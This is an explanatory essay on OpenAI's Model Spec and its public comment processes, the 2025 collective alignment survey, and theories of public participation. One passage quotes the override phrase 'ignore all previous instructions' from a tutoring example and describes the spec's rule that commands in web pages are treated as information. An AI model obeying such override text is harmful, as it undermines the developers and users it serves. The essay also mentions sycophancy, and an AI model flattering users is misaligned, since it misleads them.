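# Whether outsiders should answer AI labs' calls for public comment on model specs

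## What did OpenAI ask the public to comment on in May 2024?

A model spec is a company's written statement of how its AI models should behave, including which requests to refuse, whose instructions to follow when two people want different things, and how to talk about politics or illness. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024 and gave the public two weeks to comment. Anthropic has a similar document for its model Claude, which it calls a constitution, and Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on writing these documents, so they set out to advise developers in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

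Companies that publish a model spec sometimes ask outsiders, meaning anyone they do not employ, to comment on it. An outsider deciding whether to reply needs to know how the company uses the spec and what it has committed to do with replies.

### How a written rule reaches a model

Language models learn from examples and feedback, not from a programmed list of rules. In 2024, OpenAI planned to apply the Model Spec through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, and engineers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Written guidelines affect the model by telling the raters what to look for. If the guidelines call for one-sentence refusals with no preaching, as the 2024 draft did, raters give preachy refusals lower ratings, and over many rounds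 the model learns to stop preaching.

OpenAI (2024) described the draft as guidance for researchers and data labellers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It said it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though parts came from documentation already in use for RLHF. It was a good time to ask for comments, at least on the new parts, because nobody had yet trained a model on them. OpenAI added that it was working on techniques for models to learn directly from the text.

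OpenAI has since expanded its use of the Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) said it was training its models to align to the Spec's principles, and described everything after the overview as direct instructions to the model. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff train models towards the text, test models against it, and use it as a shared vocabulary when research, product, safety and legal teams argue about behaviour. Deliberative alignment, a newer training method, teaches a model the text of the company's policies and has it reason about them before it answers. OpenAI says such techniques help but are "not a complete solution".

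The models therefore still don't fully follow the Spec. OpenAI tries to write it zero to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so some of the text is always aspirational. Training can also lag behind an edit or teach something nobody intended. When the company rewrote the document in October 2026, it again conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, and Constantin reported that the company was testing new methods to teach the values in it. An outsider who gets a sentence changed changes what OpenAI trains its models to do, and the models' behaviour changes later if the training works.

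Anyone on OpenAI's staff can comment on the Model Spec or propose an edit, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Outside feedback is one input to that process. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays the company's current division of authority, in which OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within what is left. Members of the public have a place in that scheme as users but do not write the Spec.

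### Objectives, rules and defaults

The draft that OpenAI put out for comment had three layers. The top layer consisted of three objectives: assist the developer and end user, benefit humanity, and reflect well on OpenAI. Objectives alone were not enough because they can conflict. If a user wants help with something that would hurt another person, the first objective favours helping and the second favours refusing. OpenAI put this in mathematical terms, saying that objectives give only a partial order on preferences. This means they determine which of two possible actions is better for some pairs of actions but not for others.

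The draft had six rules for cases where OpenAI thought the stakes too high to leave open, and neither developers nor users could override them. Under "Comply with applicable laws", for instance, a model should decline to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but should tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief could pose as a shopkeeper to get this information. OpenAI accepted that risk in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the draft, and classed it as human misuse to be dealt with under its usage policies.

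The draft covered everything else with defaults, which describe how a model should behave unless a developer or user asks for something different. It listed ten, including "express uncertainty" and "ask clarifying questions when necessary". It gives the example of a request for code, which a model could answer with a chatty explanation or with just a program that runs. A general principle such as helpfulness implies some answer, but OpenAI judged it impractical for a model to work that out each time, and thought users would be better off with stable behaviour that they could override.

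One of the draft's six rules was the chain of command, which ranked conflicting instructions in the order Platform > Developer > User > Tool. "Platform" means OpenAI, and the Spec itself is treated as a platform message at the start of every conversation. Developers are customers who build products on OpenAI's models, and tools are programs, such as a web browser, that the model can call. In one worked example, a developer has set the model up as a maths tutor that gives hints but not solutions. The pupil tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints because the developer outranks the pupil. Text from a web page ranks lower still, so by default the model should treat any commands in it as information and not obey them.

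The rules did not always fit together. OpenAI made an exception under which the model should never refuse to translate, summarise or analyse text the user supplied, whatever the other rules might imply. The model should therefore translate a question about where to buy cannabis into German. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives this case as an example of how the rules could lead to contradictions. A careful reader could usefully have raised a problem like this in the comment form.

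OpenAI has since changed much of the vocabulary. By October 2025 the levels of authority were root, system, developer, user and guideline. The version of 29 October 2026 groups the guidance around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared that version with its predecessor and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

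### The terms of the invitation

In May 2024, OpenAI asked two groups for different things. The general public could send "feedback on the objectives, rules, and defaults" for two weeks, until 22 May. VentureBeat's *OpenAI posts Model Spec revealing how it wants AI to behave* reported that anyone could submit comments through a feedback form on the company's website.

The other group was "globally representative stakeholders", by which OpenAI meant policymakers, trusted institutions and domain experts, among others. The company said it would seek opportunities to engage with them as the work went on, and it set no date. It listed three things it wanted to learn from them:

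1. how they understand the approach and the individual objectives, rules and defaults;
2. whether they support them;
3. whether OpenAI should consider any additional ones.

The two requests overlap considerably, and members of the public could use the web form to answer the questions meant for stakeholders. Both requests concern the content of the draft. In its announcement, OpenAI described a wider public conversation that would include how desired behaviour "is determined", but it didn't ask about that in either request. Someone who thought the rules were sensible but objected to OpenAI writing them had no obvious place to say so.

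OpenAI asked in particular for comments on the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", under which the model should inform people without trying to influence them. Its example was a user who insists that the Earth is flat. The model should first point out the scientific consensus. If the user repeats the claim, the ideal reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model is not there to persuade. OpenAI marked as worse a reply that declined to endorse the claim and cited the scientific evidence against it. In a note beside the example, the company wrote that the principle raised questions about a model's responsibility to avoid reinforcing misinformation and about how to determine what is factual. OpenAI had plainly not settled these questions, and it later rewrote the principle. The draft also applied the default to a harder case, a user who asks whether taking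 fentanyl twice a week is bad. There the model should explain the dangers and suggest help without condemning the user.

In return for comments, OpenAI promised only to share updates over the following year on changes to the Model Spec, its response to feedback, and its research on shaping model behaviour. It did not promise to publish the comments, reply to the people who sent them, or adopt any of them. A single blog post with a paragraph on feedback would have kept the promise, so someone could spend a weekend on a detailed submission and never learn whether anybody had read it.

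OpenAI's staff gave a further reason for publishing, which applies even if no comment ever changed the text. Joanne Jang, a product manager there, said the framework would help draw a clearer line between what is intentional and what is a bug, The Verge Today reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, made the same point at the launch. If a chatbot will not tell a flat-earther he is wrong, for example, a critic needs a public text to know whether the company wants this or has failed to prevent it, and so whether to argue with the policy or report a fault. The May 2024 form was for arguing with the policy. Reporting a fault requires a published text to compare the model's behavior with, but no consultation.

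By May 2024, OpenAI had been experimenting with public input for about a year. In 2023 it set up a grant programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which paid ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help decide what rules AI systems should follow. In January 2024 it announced a Collective Alignment team to continue the work internally, and it presented the Model Spec as a complement to that work. The grant teams had tried tools such as video deliberation and crowdsourced audits of models. The web form for comments on the Spec, open for a fortnight, was much simpler, but anyone could use it without an invitation.

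### Where a comment can go now

OpenAI's *The Model Spec Feedback*, the page that held the 2024 comment form, now has only a notice that the form is closed and that the company will continue to communicate changes.

OpenAI asked for feedback again in February 2025, when it released the next major version. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) ends with a feedback link and sets no deadline. That link probably led to the same form. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Who exactly created the Model Spec, and why is there no transparency?*, a user asked for the names of the people behind the rules. A reply written after OpenAI had released the text on GitHub, a site for sharing and revising files, directed the user to a "dedicated feedback form" whose address appears to be that of the closed page. If so, the public can no longer comment through the 2025 link either.

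The GitHub copy is still useful to a commenter because it lets a reader compare versions and see exactly what changed. OpenAI keeps the source text there, along with a sample of its test prompts and an archive of released versions going back to February 2025, all free for anyone to copy and alter. However, the repository's front page has no instructions for sending comments and no promise to read them. GitHub lets people file comments on a project if its owner permits it, but that falls short of an established channel for sending feedback to OpenAI.

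Other ways of giving input require being selected. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which reports a survey of about 1,000 people, lists expert input and "global listening sessions" alongside the company's feedback forms. An outsider cannot simply decide to join a recruited survey panel, but anyone can criticise the spec in public, and OpenAI names public critiques among the sources of past changes.

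The newest call dates from 29 October 2026. Constantin reported that OpenAI was asking the public where they disagree with the balance struck in the rewritten Spec, but gave no form, address or closing date. The announcement, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has a section headed "What comes next", which is the sensible place to look for current instructions. Edits made without a blog post are also worth watching for. OpenAI warned in February 2025 that it would stop writing a post for every update, and its *Model Release Notes* record changes in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The notes describe each revision as already made, and none of the notes includes a call for comments.

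## What became of the comments in later versions of the Model Spec?

OpenAI released the next major version of the Model Spec on 12 February 2025, nine months after it opened the comment form. OpenAI wrote that it had "incorporated feedback from the first version", along with lessons from alignment research and from serving users. It had also run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The company said these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, but that early insights from them "directly informed some modifications".

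OpenAI did not say which ones. In that announcement, it gave no count of the comments, quoted none of them, and did not answer them point by point. It didn't answer them that way in its longer accounts of work on the Spec, from August 2025 and March 2026, either, and it seems not to have published such a reply anywhere else. Anyone who wants to know whether the comments had an effect has to compare the versions and guess what caused the changes.

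### Correcting the flat-earther

The best place to look is the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which included the example of the flat-earther and on which OpenAI had specifically asked for comments.

By February 2025, guidance on this subject was in a chapter called "Seek the truth together", which OpenAI described as a balance. The model should not steer users with an agenda and should be objective by default, which preserves the worry about persuasion behind the 2024 wording. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, developers also could not present a model as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda. But the model should clarify assumptions and "give critical feedback when appropriate", and a claim that the Earth is flat fairly obviously calls for such feedback. The reply that OpenAI had marked as worse in 2024, which declined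 to endorse that claim and gave the evidence, would be hard to fault under the new principles.

OpenAI described this second side as "requests we've heard and improved on", the closest it came to linking a particular passage to what outsiders wanted, but it didn't say that the requests came through the form. A Verge article reposted by TechYes said the team was targeting sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users, and people had many ways to complain about that besides the form. OpenAI had also admitted in 2024 that the principle raised questions it had not answered, so its staff might well have rewritten it without any comments. This change is still probably the most likely case of the 2024 consultation having an effect, because OpenAI asked about this exact default and then partly reversed it.

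Later revisions continued in the same direction. In October 2025, OpenAI added examples for users who show signs of delusion, in which the model acknowledges their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. In August 2026, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The October 2026 version lets a user explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reported that the model should not infer such a wish from a guess about what the user wants to hear.

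### Sexual content

One of the six rules in the 2024 draft barred models from producing content unsuitable for a professional setting, such as erotica or extreme gore. In a note beside the rule, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such content in age-appropriate contexts, so the company was already considering a change before it received any comments.

Users and developers then asked for a "grown-up mode", according to the TechYes article. By February 2025 OpenAI was looking for ways to allow some adult content while keeping its ban on deepfakes. It said any change would come with usage policies and safeguards.

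OpenAI only partly relaxed the written rule. Its heading in February 2025 was "Don't respond with erotica or gore". According to Mowshowitz's review of that version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the only content it banned outright was sexual content involving minors, which a model could not even translate or summarise. Erotica and gore fell into a milder category of sensitive content, which a model could produce in specific, appropriate circumstances. A model could also transform such material if a user supplied it, for example by translating a sex scene from the user's novel, but it would normally still refuse a simple request for erotica.

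OpenAI reconsidered its rule on erotica after its August 2025 survey, described below, and again chose not to loosen it. In December 2025 it added stricter rules for users aged 13 to 17, under which models refuse sexualised role-play. In its release notes for the five revisions between September 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI announced no general permission to write erotica for adults. It is hard to say what the comments added, since the demand was public and OpenAI was open to it from the start. Even if the company had loosened the rule completely, its own note from 2024 would have explained the change as well as the comments did.

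### Why a match does not prove influence

A month after the form closed, Mowshowitz published *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, in which he called the draft "pretty solid" for a first attempt and suggested some improvements and one addition. He attributed many of his disagreements with OpenAI to different priorities. Much of the rest of his review was about making clear which parts of the draft were rules and which were defaults.

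The 2025 text is clearer on this point. Mowshowitz summarised the chain of command as now running Platform > Developer > User > Guideline > Untrusted Text, which gave the weakest defaults their own level. When instructions at the same level conflicted, explicit ones overrode implicit ones, and after that later ones overrode earlier ones. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI labelled every section with a level of authority, so readers can see whether a user may override it and whether that takes an explicit request or only a hint. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly overridden the guideline against swearing.

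The 2025 text doesn't show whether Mowshowitz's review influenced OpenAI, because it would look the same if OpenAI had read somebody else's review or none at all. OpenAI was training models on the document and testing them against it, so its researchers would have run into the same ambiguity within weeks. Other readers had complained about it too, including DeepLearning.AI, which had pointed out that the rules could contradict each other. A long review with many suggestions will also match a later version somewhere by chance, and people tend to remember the matches.

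Better evidence would be an acknowledgement from OpenAI, or a change so unusual that two people were unlikely to think of it independently. Mowshowitz suggested some changes of this kind in November 2026, including four categories of risk where the new Spec has three. He also objected to a sentence telling the model to treat the *side* effects of its actions as real even in an apparent test, because he thought it should treat the direct effects as real too. If the next version makes both changes, the case for influence will be stronger than it is for anything in the 2025 text. OpenAI has not adopted some of his other suggestions. He wanted the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious" to have more authority, but OpenAI removed them as sections when it retired most of its style guidance.

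### The survey of August 2025

OpenAI has documented one survey far better than the comment form. It published the results on 27 August 2025 under the name collective alignment, its term for research that turns public views into rules for model behaviour. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States. All had to be able to read English, but they could write their reasons in their native language.

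The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each of them saw between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer. One request asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each request the participant:

- ranked four possible answers and explained the ranking;
- rated a set of ready-made criteria for a good answer, such as presenting arguments on both sides;
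- could write further criteria and rate those.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that is given the text of the Spec and ranks the same four answers in the order the text seems to imply. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI probably counted pairs of answers, in which case random guessing would score 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Participants and the ranker disagreed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The flat-earther example falls in that last area, so participants still disagreed with the Spec on the subject OpenAI had singled out in 2024.

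The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, so it is only a rough measure of agreement with the Spec itself. OpenAI gave the example of the sentence "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which readers could apply differently and so produce different rankings. OpenAI's ranker was also trained on human preference data. Some of the agreement may come from that training and would have appeared even if the Spec had been rather different.

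### From rankings to proposed edits

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new wording. In the automated one, a reasoning model reviewed cases where participants disagreed with the ranker, along with the participants' reasons, and proposed changes to the Spec. The ranker then ranked the answers again using the changed text, and the system selected the proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI ran this on large batches of conversations, which could reveal broad patterns, and on one conversation at a time, which could reveal subtler problems. The two sets of proposals overlapped substantially.

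In the other method, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported each change, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. For instance, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, a researcher could not read every response from a much larger group.

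Both methods infer a general rule from opinions about particular answers. Someone who prefers a balanced answer about basic income has not necessarily endorsed a sentence about balance that will also govern answers about vaccines. OpenAI acknowledged that the way to settle this is to ask people about the proposed change and its consequences, but it did not ask participants about the final proposals. The automated method also favours wording that works on one particular ranker, and OpenAI warned that a different base model could produce different results.

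OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It divided them into clarifications, where it already intended what participants wanted but the Spec's wording was unclear, and changes of principle. It said it was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the chain of command. Reviewers weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and practical questions such as whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended.

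### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

One adopted change concerned political content. OwnYourAI, a vendor's blog, reported that OpenAI clarified that models may write political content for broad audiences whatever its viewpoint. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also describes an update to the guidance on political content. Under the clarified guidance, a model could write a campaign speech for the general public, whichever party the speech favoured. This is a clarification in OpenAI's sense because the Spec's existing rule was against the *targeted* manipulation of political views.

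OpenAI said two areas stood out among the proposals it did not adopt. Judging by its reasons, these were political content tailored to particular people or groups, and erotica for adults. It worried that a permissive rule on tailored political content could enable mass manipulation. A participant who ranks four answers to one request has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign sends a million such requests. On erotica, OpenAI noted that participants had judged the answers without weighing children's safety or the risk of users becoming emotionally reliant on the model.

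The first reason is fair, because the study's design could not have revealed the danger OpenAI feared. It also means participants had the least effect where they most disagreed with the Spec.

In January 2026 OpenAI's researchers released a cleaned-up dataset from the same participants (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). It contains 986 of the requests and around 15,000 criteria for good answers, many in the participants' own words. The criteria often conflict. On basic income, one participant wanted the model to stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming, while another criterion was that it take a clear, one-sided stance. In a follow-up, the researchers scored new answers against the criteria, and 982 people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. Outsiders can read what these participants wanted, unlike the comments of May 2024, but the dataset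 does not link any criterion to an edit in the Spec.

### The revisions since September 2025

OpenAI released the updated Spec on 12 September 2025, sixteen days after it reported the survey. The release notes include "several other improvements based on public input" from collective alignment, near the end of a list mostly about authority levels and agents (models that take actions such as sending emails). OpenAI credited no public input in its notes for the next three revisions, or in the note for October 2026 as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

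| Revision | Main changes | Public input credited in the note |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Authority levels, rules for agents, style of refusals | Yes, for "several" unnamed improvements |
| October 2025 | Delusions and mania, emotional reliance, authority of tool outputs | No |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | No |
| August 2026 | Teenagers' relationships with models, false premises, limits of capabilities | No |
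| October 2026 | Five values, context and memory, most style guidance retired | No |

These notes are short, so outsiders may have influenced changes without being credited. But the stated changes mostly follow OpenAI's products and the risks that came with them. The company linked the rules for agents to its release of ChatGPT Agent, and the rules for teenagers to its work on services for them.

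The origin of an edit can be unclear even when the edit is documented. In September 2025 OpenAI added a principle that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions, for example by preferring steps they can reverse. In October 2026 it lowered that principle from root level, which nobody can override, to user level. Mowshowitz found the change in the Spec's changelog and was sorry to see it. The entry he quotes records the new level but gives no reason for the change.

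In March 2026 OpenAI said that "many changes" since the first release had come from public feedback, received through forms, published critiques and efforts to gather democratic input, but it didn't name any of the changes. It listed public feedback as one of four regular sources of updates, along with problems that staff find in testing, changes to company policy, and new products. This feedback includes complaints about how a model behaves as well as comments on the spec's text.

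Dozens of employees have written parts of the Spec, and many more give input from research, engineering, legal, communications and other departments. OpenAI described much of the writing as translating decisions from wider work on safety and policy into simpler, more consistent language. Outsiders cannot propose edits directly, as staff can, so they need someone inside to take up their suggestions. They may also be objecting to a decision that another team made months before.

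## Do these exercises give the public a real say, or mainly build legitimacy?

Members of the public can influence the text of a model spec through their comments without having the authority to force or block a change against the company's wishes. OpenAI's record suggests that they have had some influence, most of it hard to trace, and no authority. Legitimacy gives people good reason to accept rules they did not choose, and a company may gain it, or the appearance of it, from a consultation that changed nothing. The dispute is therefore about whether influence at the company's discretion is worth having, and whether it gives anyone a reason to accept the result.

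In its account of the 2025 survey, OpenAI wrote that "a key goal of our work here is increasing legitimacy". It worried that a process with many automated parts might not provide enough legitimacy, because people find those parts hard to interpret.

### Where a comment form sits on Arnstein's ladder

The usual measure of public participation comes from town planning. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of public involvement by how much power they give to the people affected. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban areas, and thought much of what officials called participation was an empty ritual.

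Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are "nonparticipation", in which officials try to educate or cure the citizens. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are what she called tokenism. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

Open comment belongs on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, consultation. Arnstein accepted that asking for opinions can be a legitimate step towards fuller participation, but she called consultation on its own "a window-dressing ritual" because it doesn't assure people that anyone will consider their views. In one of her examples, poor mothers repeatedly put small playgrounds at the top of their wish lists in surveys. They didn't know what else was on offer, so they asked for something small that they might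 get. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) ranks these methods even lower than Arnstein did, putting surveys and requests for comment under nonparticipation. Arnstein's placement seems fairer to OpenAI, since a form and a survey at least carry opinions to the company. When a company invites experts to advise on a draft, as Anthropic did with its constitution, they are probably one rung higher, on placation, where outsiders may advise but those in power still decide.

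Arnstein admitted that her ladder simplifies, and thought real life might need 150 rungs. She was also writing about people whose homes and services depended on city government. Someone who dislikes the Model Spec can use a different chatbot, although they will still live among millions of people who use ChatGPT.

### Who sets the agenda

Critics of company consultations object first to companies choosing the questions. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that AI companies decide when to consult, what to discuss and which recommendations are feasible. A company can, deliberately or not, leave out contentious matters and consult only on what least disturbs its business. The 2024 form fits this description, since OpenAI asked about the rules but not who should write them. The survey does too, and OpenAI conceded that its choice of prompts shaped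 the feedback.

Cohen and Suzor also doubt that adding up preferences reveals the public interest. Even a serious threat may never get a majority's attention if it mainly affects a small group. They want contestability, meaning that outside groups can challenge a company's decisions and expect a response. This requires that groups can organise, that power is divided so somebody can check the company's leaders, and that outsiders have independent sources of information. A web form that collects individual submissions without sharing them provides none of these conditions.

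Formally dividing power may not be enough either. Cohen and Suzor cite OpenAI's non-profit board, which had formal authority over the company. It dismissed Sam Altman in late 2023, but pressure from staff and investors brought him back. They also note that outside groups often need personal contacts or a public scandal to get a response from a technology company. An open form has an advantage here, because people can use it without knowing anyone at OpenAI.

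The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, argues in an Effective Altruism Forum essay that OpenAI's 2023 grant programme looked like "market research masquerading as a public good". In its view, OpenAI asked how AI could improve democracy when it should have asked how to develop AI democratically. The funded teams' findings were purely advisory and had no connection to decisions about releasing models.

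Companies do act on market research, so "market research" is a slightly odd insult for these exercises. A commenter who wants one sentence fixed might be happy to be treated as a customer. But a company has little reason to act on a finding that would cost it money, and the people it asked cannot make it do so.

### What people inside the companies said

Groves and her colleagues, then at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, studied the same problem by interviewing 12 people for an hour each between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies and three were outside experts. The researchers had sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted were already interested in public participation.

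Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of public participation but struggled to practise it. It took time and money, no team was clearly responsible for it, and staff at larger companies had to justify it in terms of revenue. The interviewees most often mentioned consulting outsiders, usually subject experts rather than the general public. One recalled a project where the instruction was to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. Groves and colleagues concluded that companies' piecemeal efforts gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect.

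Two interviewees brought up participation-washing, which means inviting people to take part in a decision they have no power over so that it looks shared. Whether OpenAI's exercises fit that description depends on how much the company pretends that the public shares in the decision. In its account of the survey, OpenAI lists the limitations at length and says that internal reviewers decided what to adopt. But the account opens with the claim that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and a reader who stopped there could easily misunderstand who approves the Spec.

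The interviews ended before OpenAI's grant programme, Anthropic's experiment with a publicly written constitution, and the first Model Spec. Interviewees said companies had no incentive to publish what they learned from participation. That has partly changed, since OpenAI has released its survey data and described its methods. The finding about power has held up better. OpenAI is most reluctant to change the rules at the top of the chain of command, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users cannot switch off. Participants also never checked the final proposals, so OpenAI made the final judgment about what they had meant.

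### Authorship and traceability

Even if OpenAI ran a perfect comment process and answered every submission, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, would still see a problem, because a private company would still write rules that govern what many people can say and learn. Abiri defines legitimacy sociologically, as a widespread belief that those in power use it rightfully. This definition concerns whether people accept that power more than whether they have good reason to, but the argument applies to both.

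Abiri's main evidence comes from social media, where platforms gave people far more opportunity to speak, but the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules. Meta responded with its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about posts. Abiri thinks such procedures can justify how a company moderates speech, but not why it should have that power. Abiri's remedy would be to bring model rulebooks under binding public law or joint regulation and give the people affected ways to challenge them.

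If that is right, no comment form can give OpenAI the authority it lacks. But commenting may still be useful, because someone could get a bad sentence removed from the spec.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) addresses the practical complaint that outsiders can rarely connect a contribution to a change. It proposes a public ledger that gives each contribution a permanent identifier, linking it to any resulting edit and to a test that people can rerun on later versions of the system. If a later model fails the test, everyone can see that the company has let the improvement lapse. Mushkani based the design on documents from four urban-planning projects and has not yet shown that it works in a live system.

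OpenAI's GitHub archive and test prompts already supply some of what a ledger of public influence would need, but not the links from comments to edits. Recording influence would not create it, and an accurate ledger might show that OpenAI ignored nearly every comment.

### What can be said for the companies

Outsiders can hold a company to its published spec even if it ignores their comments. In March 2026 OpenAI highlighted commitments in its Spec about its own conduct, including that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (instructions that users normally don't see) to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. It also said that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A journalist who caught the company breaking either commitment could quote its own words against it. OpenAI also argues that published rules constrain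 it because it has to make any change explicit.

This kind of accountability relies on embarrassment, and OpenAI can rewrite a commitment that becomes inconvenient. Still, abandoning a commitment publicly hurts a company more than doing so privately. Abiri, too, thinks that publishing stable rules and applying them consistently helps show that power is not arbitrary.

Companies can also have good reasons to refuse what the public asks for. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), many survey participants wanted tailored political content, which OpenAI refused to allow. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred even though it said that allowing it matched its own earlier intentions. Participants had judged single answers without considering risks such as mass persuasion, so simply following the majority would have been a poor way to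 respect them.

But Arnstein's playground example suggests a better response than overruling the participants. OpenAI could have explained its worry about mass persuasion to the same people and asked again. If most had changed their minds, its refusal would have had much better support. If not, OpenAI would have learned that the disagreement was real. The company itself said future work needs methods that give participants more context and more time to deliberate.

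Others think that more participation is the wrong goal. In *Against Democratizing AI* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes five objections to calls for broader and deeper public involvement in AI governance:

- the calls rest on weak grounds, because they do not answer a demand for legitimation;
- they duplicate existing governance structures;
- participation uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices;
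- it is morally short-sighted and creates oversights and moral problems of its own;
- it is the wrong kind of response, in theory and in practice.

He would rather make administrative and executive processes more democratic. The objection about resources clearly applies to open comment periods, since people with spare time and professional knowledge can write long submissions and most others cannot. He and Abiri disagree on the first objection, because Abiri thinks private power over AI does need public authorisation. Yet both would direct effort towards public institutions, and neither gives much reason to trust a company's online comment process.

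In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer the sceptics by identifying eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible but mistaken. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) reply more specifically to the charge of duplication. They argue that governments move slowly and have authority only within their borders, while AI companies are closer to the facts and operate across many countries. Decisions such as what ChatGPT should tell a teenager have to be made now, and OpenAI currently makes them.

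### A procedure with a duty to answer

Under the notice-and-comment process, a US federal agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and must by law respond to the significant ones. If it ignores a serious objection, people affected by the rule can sue, and a court may strike the rule down. Commenters can't dictate what the rule says, but they can compel an answer, which gives them more than influence but less than full authority.

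The duty takes a lot of time and work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles that took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it wrote a 200-page preamble although the law requires only a "concise general statement". OpenAI, by contrast, revised the Model Spec five times in under fourteen months. A company whose models change every few months could hardly work at the agency's pace, and users would suffer if it took three years to correct a rule about something like suicidal teenagers.

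A legal duty does not make commenters equal, either. Trade associations and large firms comment on many rules and can pay for the legal and technical work that makes an objection hard to dismiss, so these repeat players tend to dominate. Cohen and Suzor describe similar patterns elsewhere, including industry's long dominance of Europe's technical standards bodies. Model specs will probably have repeat players too, such as Mowshowitz, who has reviewed several versions at length.

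OpenAI could copy the duty to give reasons, though without lawsuits nobody could enforce it. The company could group the comments by subject and publish a few pages on why it accepted or rejected the main proposals. This would still be far more than commenters received in 2024.

### Four questions for any consultation

Ovadya and colleagues offer a more precise scale than Arnstein's, with six levels that measure how much power a company has handed over. At level 0, the company decides alone. At level 1, it consults a public process when it likes, on a subject it chooses, and interprets the results itself. At level 2, the process produces a finished decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under criteria or a procedure set in advance. From level 3 up, decisions bind the company. At level 4, certain events automatically trigger a binding process, and at level 5, the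 public system also decides when and how to use such processes.

Ovadya and colleagues apply the scale to Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. Anthropic removed duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the clauses to train a released model. Ovadya and colleagues count this as a move from level 0 to level 1, and say it could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how to accept or reject the public's rules.

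One clause is a small result, but it is more definite than any that people can point to from the 2024 comment form. Giving the public more power might not have helped. The Odyssean Institute noticed that the public's list included "AI should be more convenient", and blamed the organisers for not giving participants enough context. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against binding a company to the output of a badly informed process.

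OpenAI's 2025 survey also fits level 1. The 2024 form is harder to rate because the scale is meant for representative groups, and the form was answered by whoever chose to respond. Four simpler questions can be applied to all of these exercises, including the consultation of named experts on Claude's constitution.

| Exercise | Who set the questions? | Are the inputs public? | Are refusals explained? | Can anyone outside compel a change? |
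|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's comment form, 2024 | OpenAI | No | No | No |
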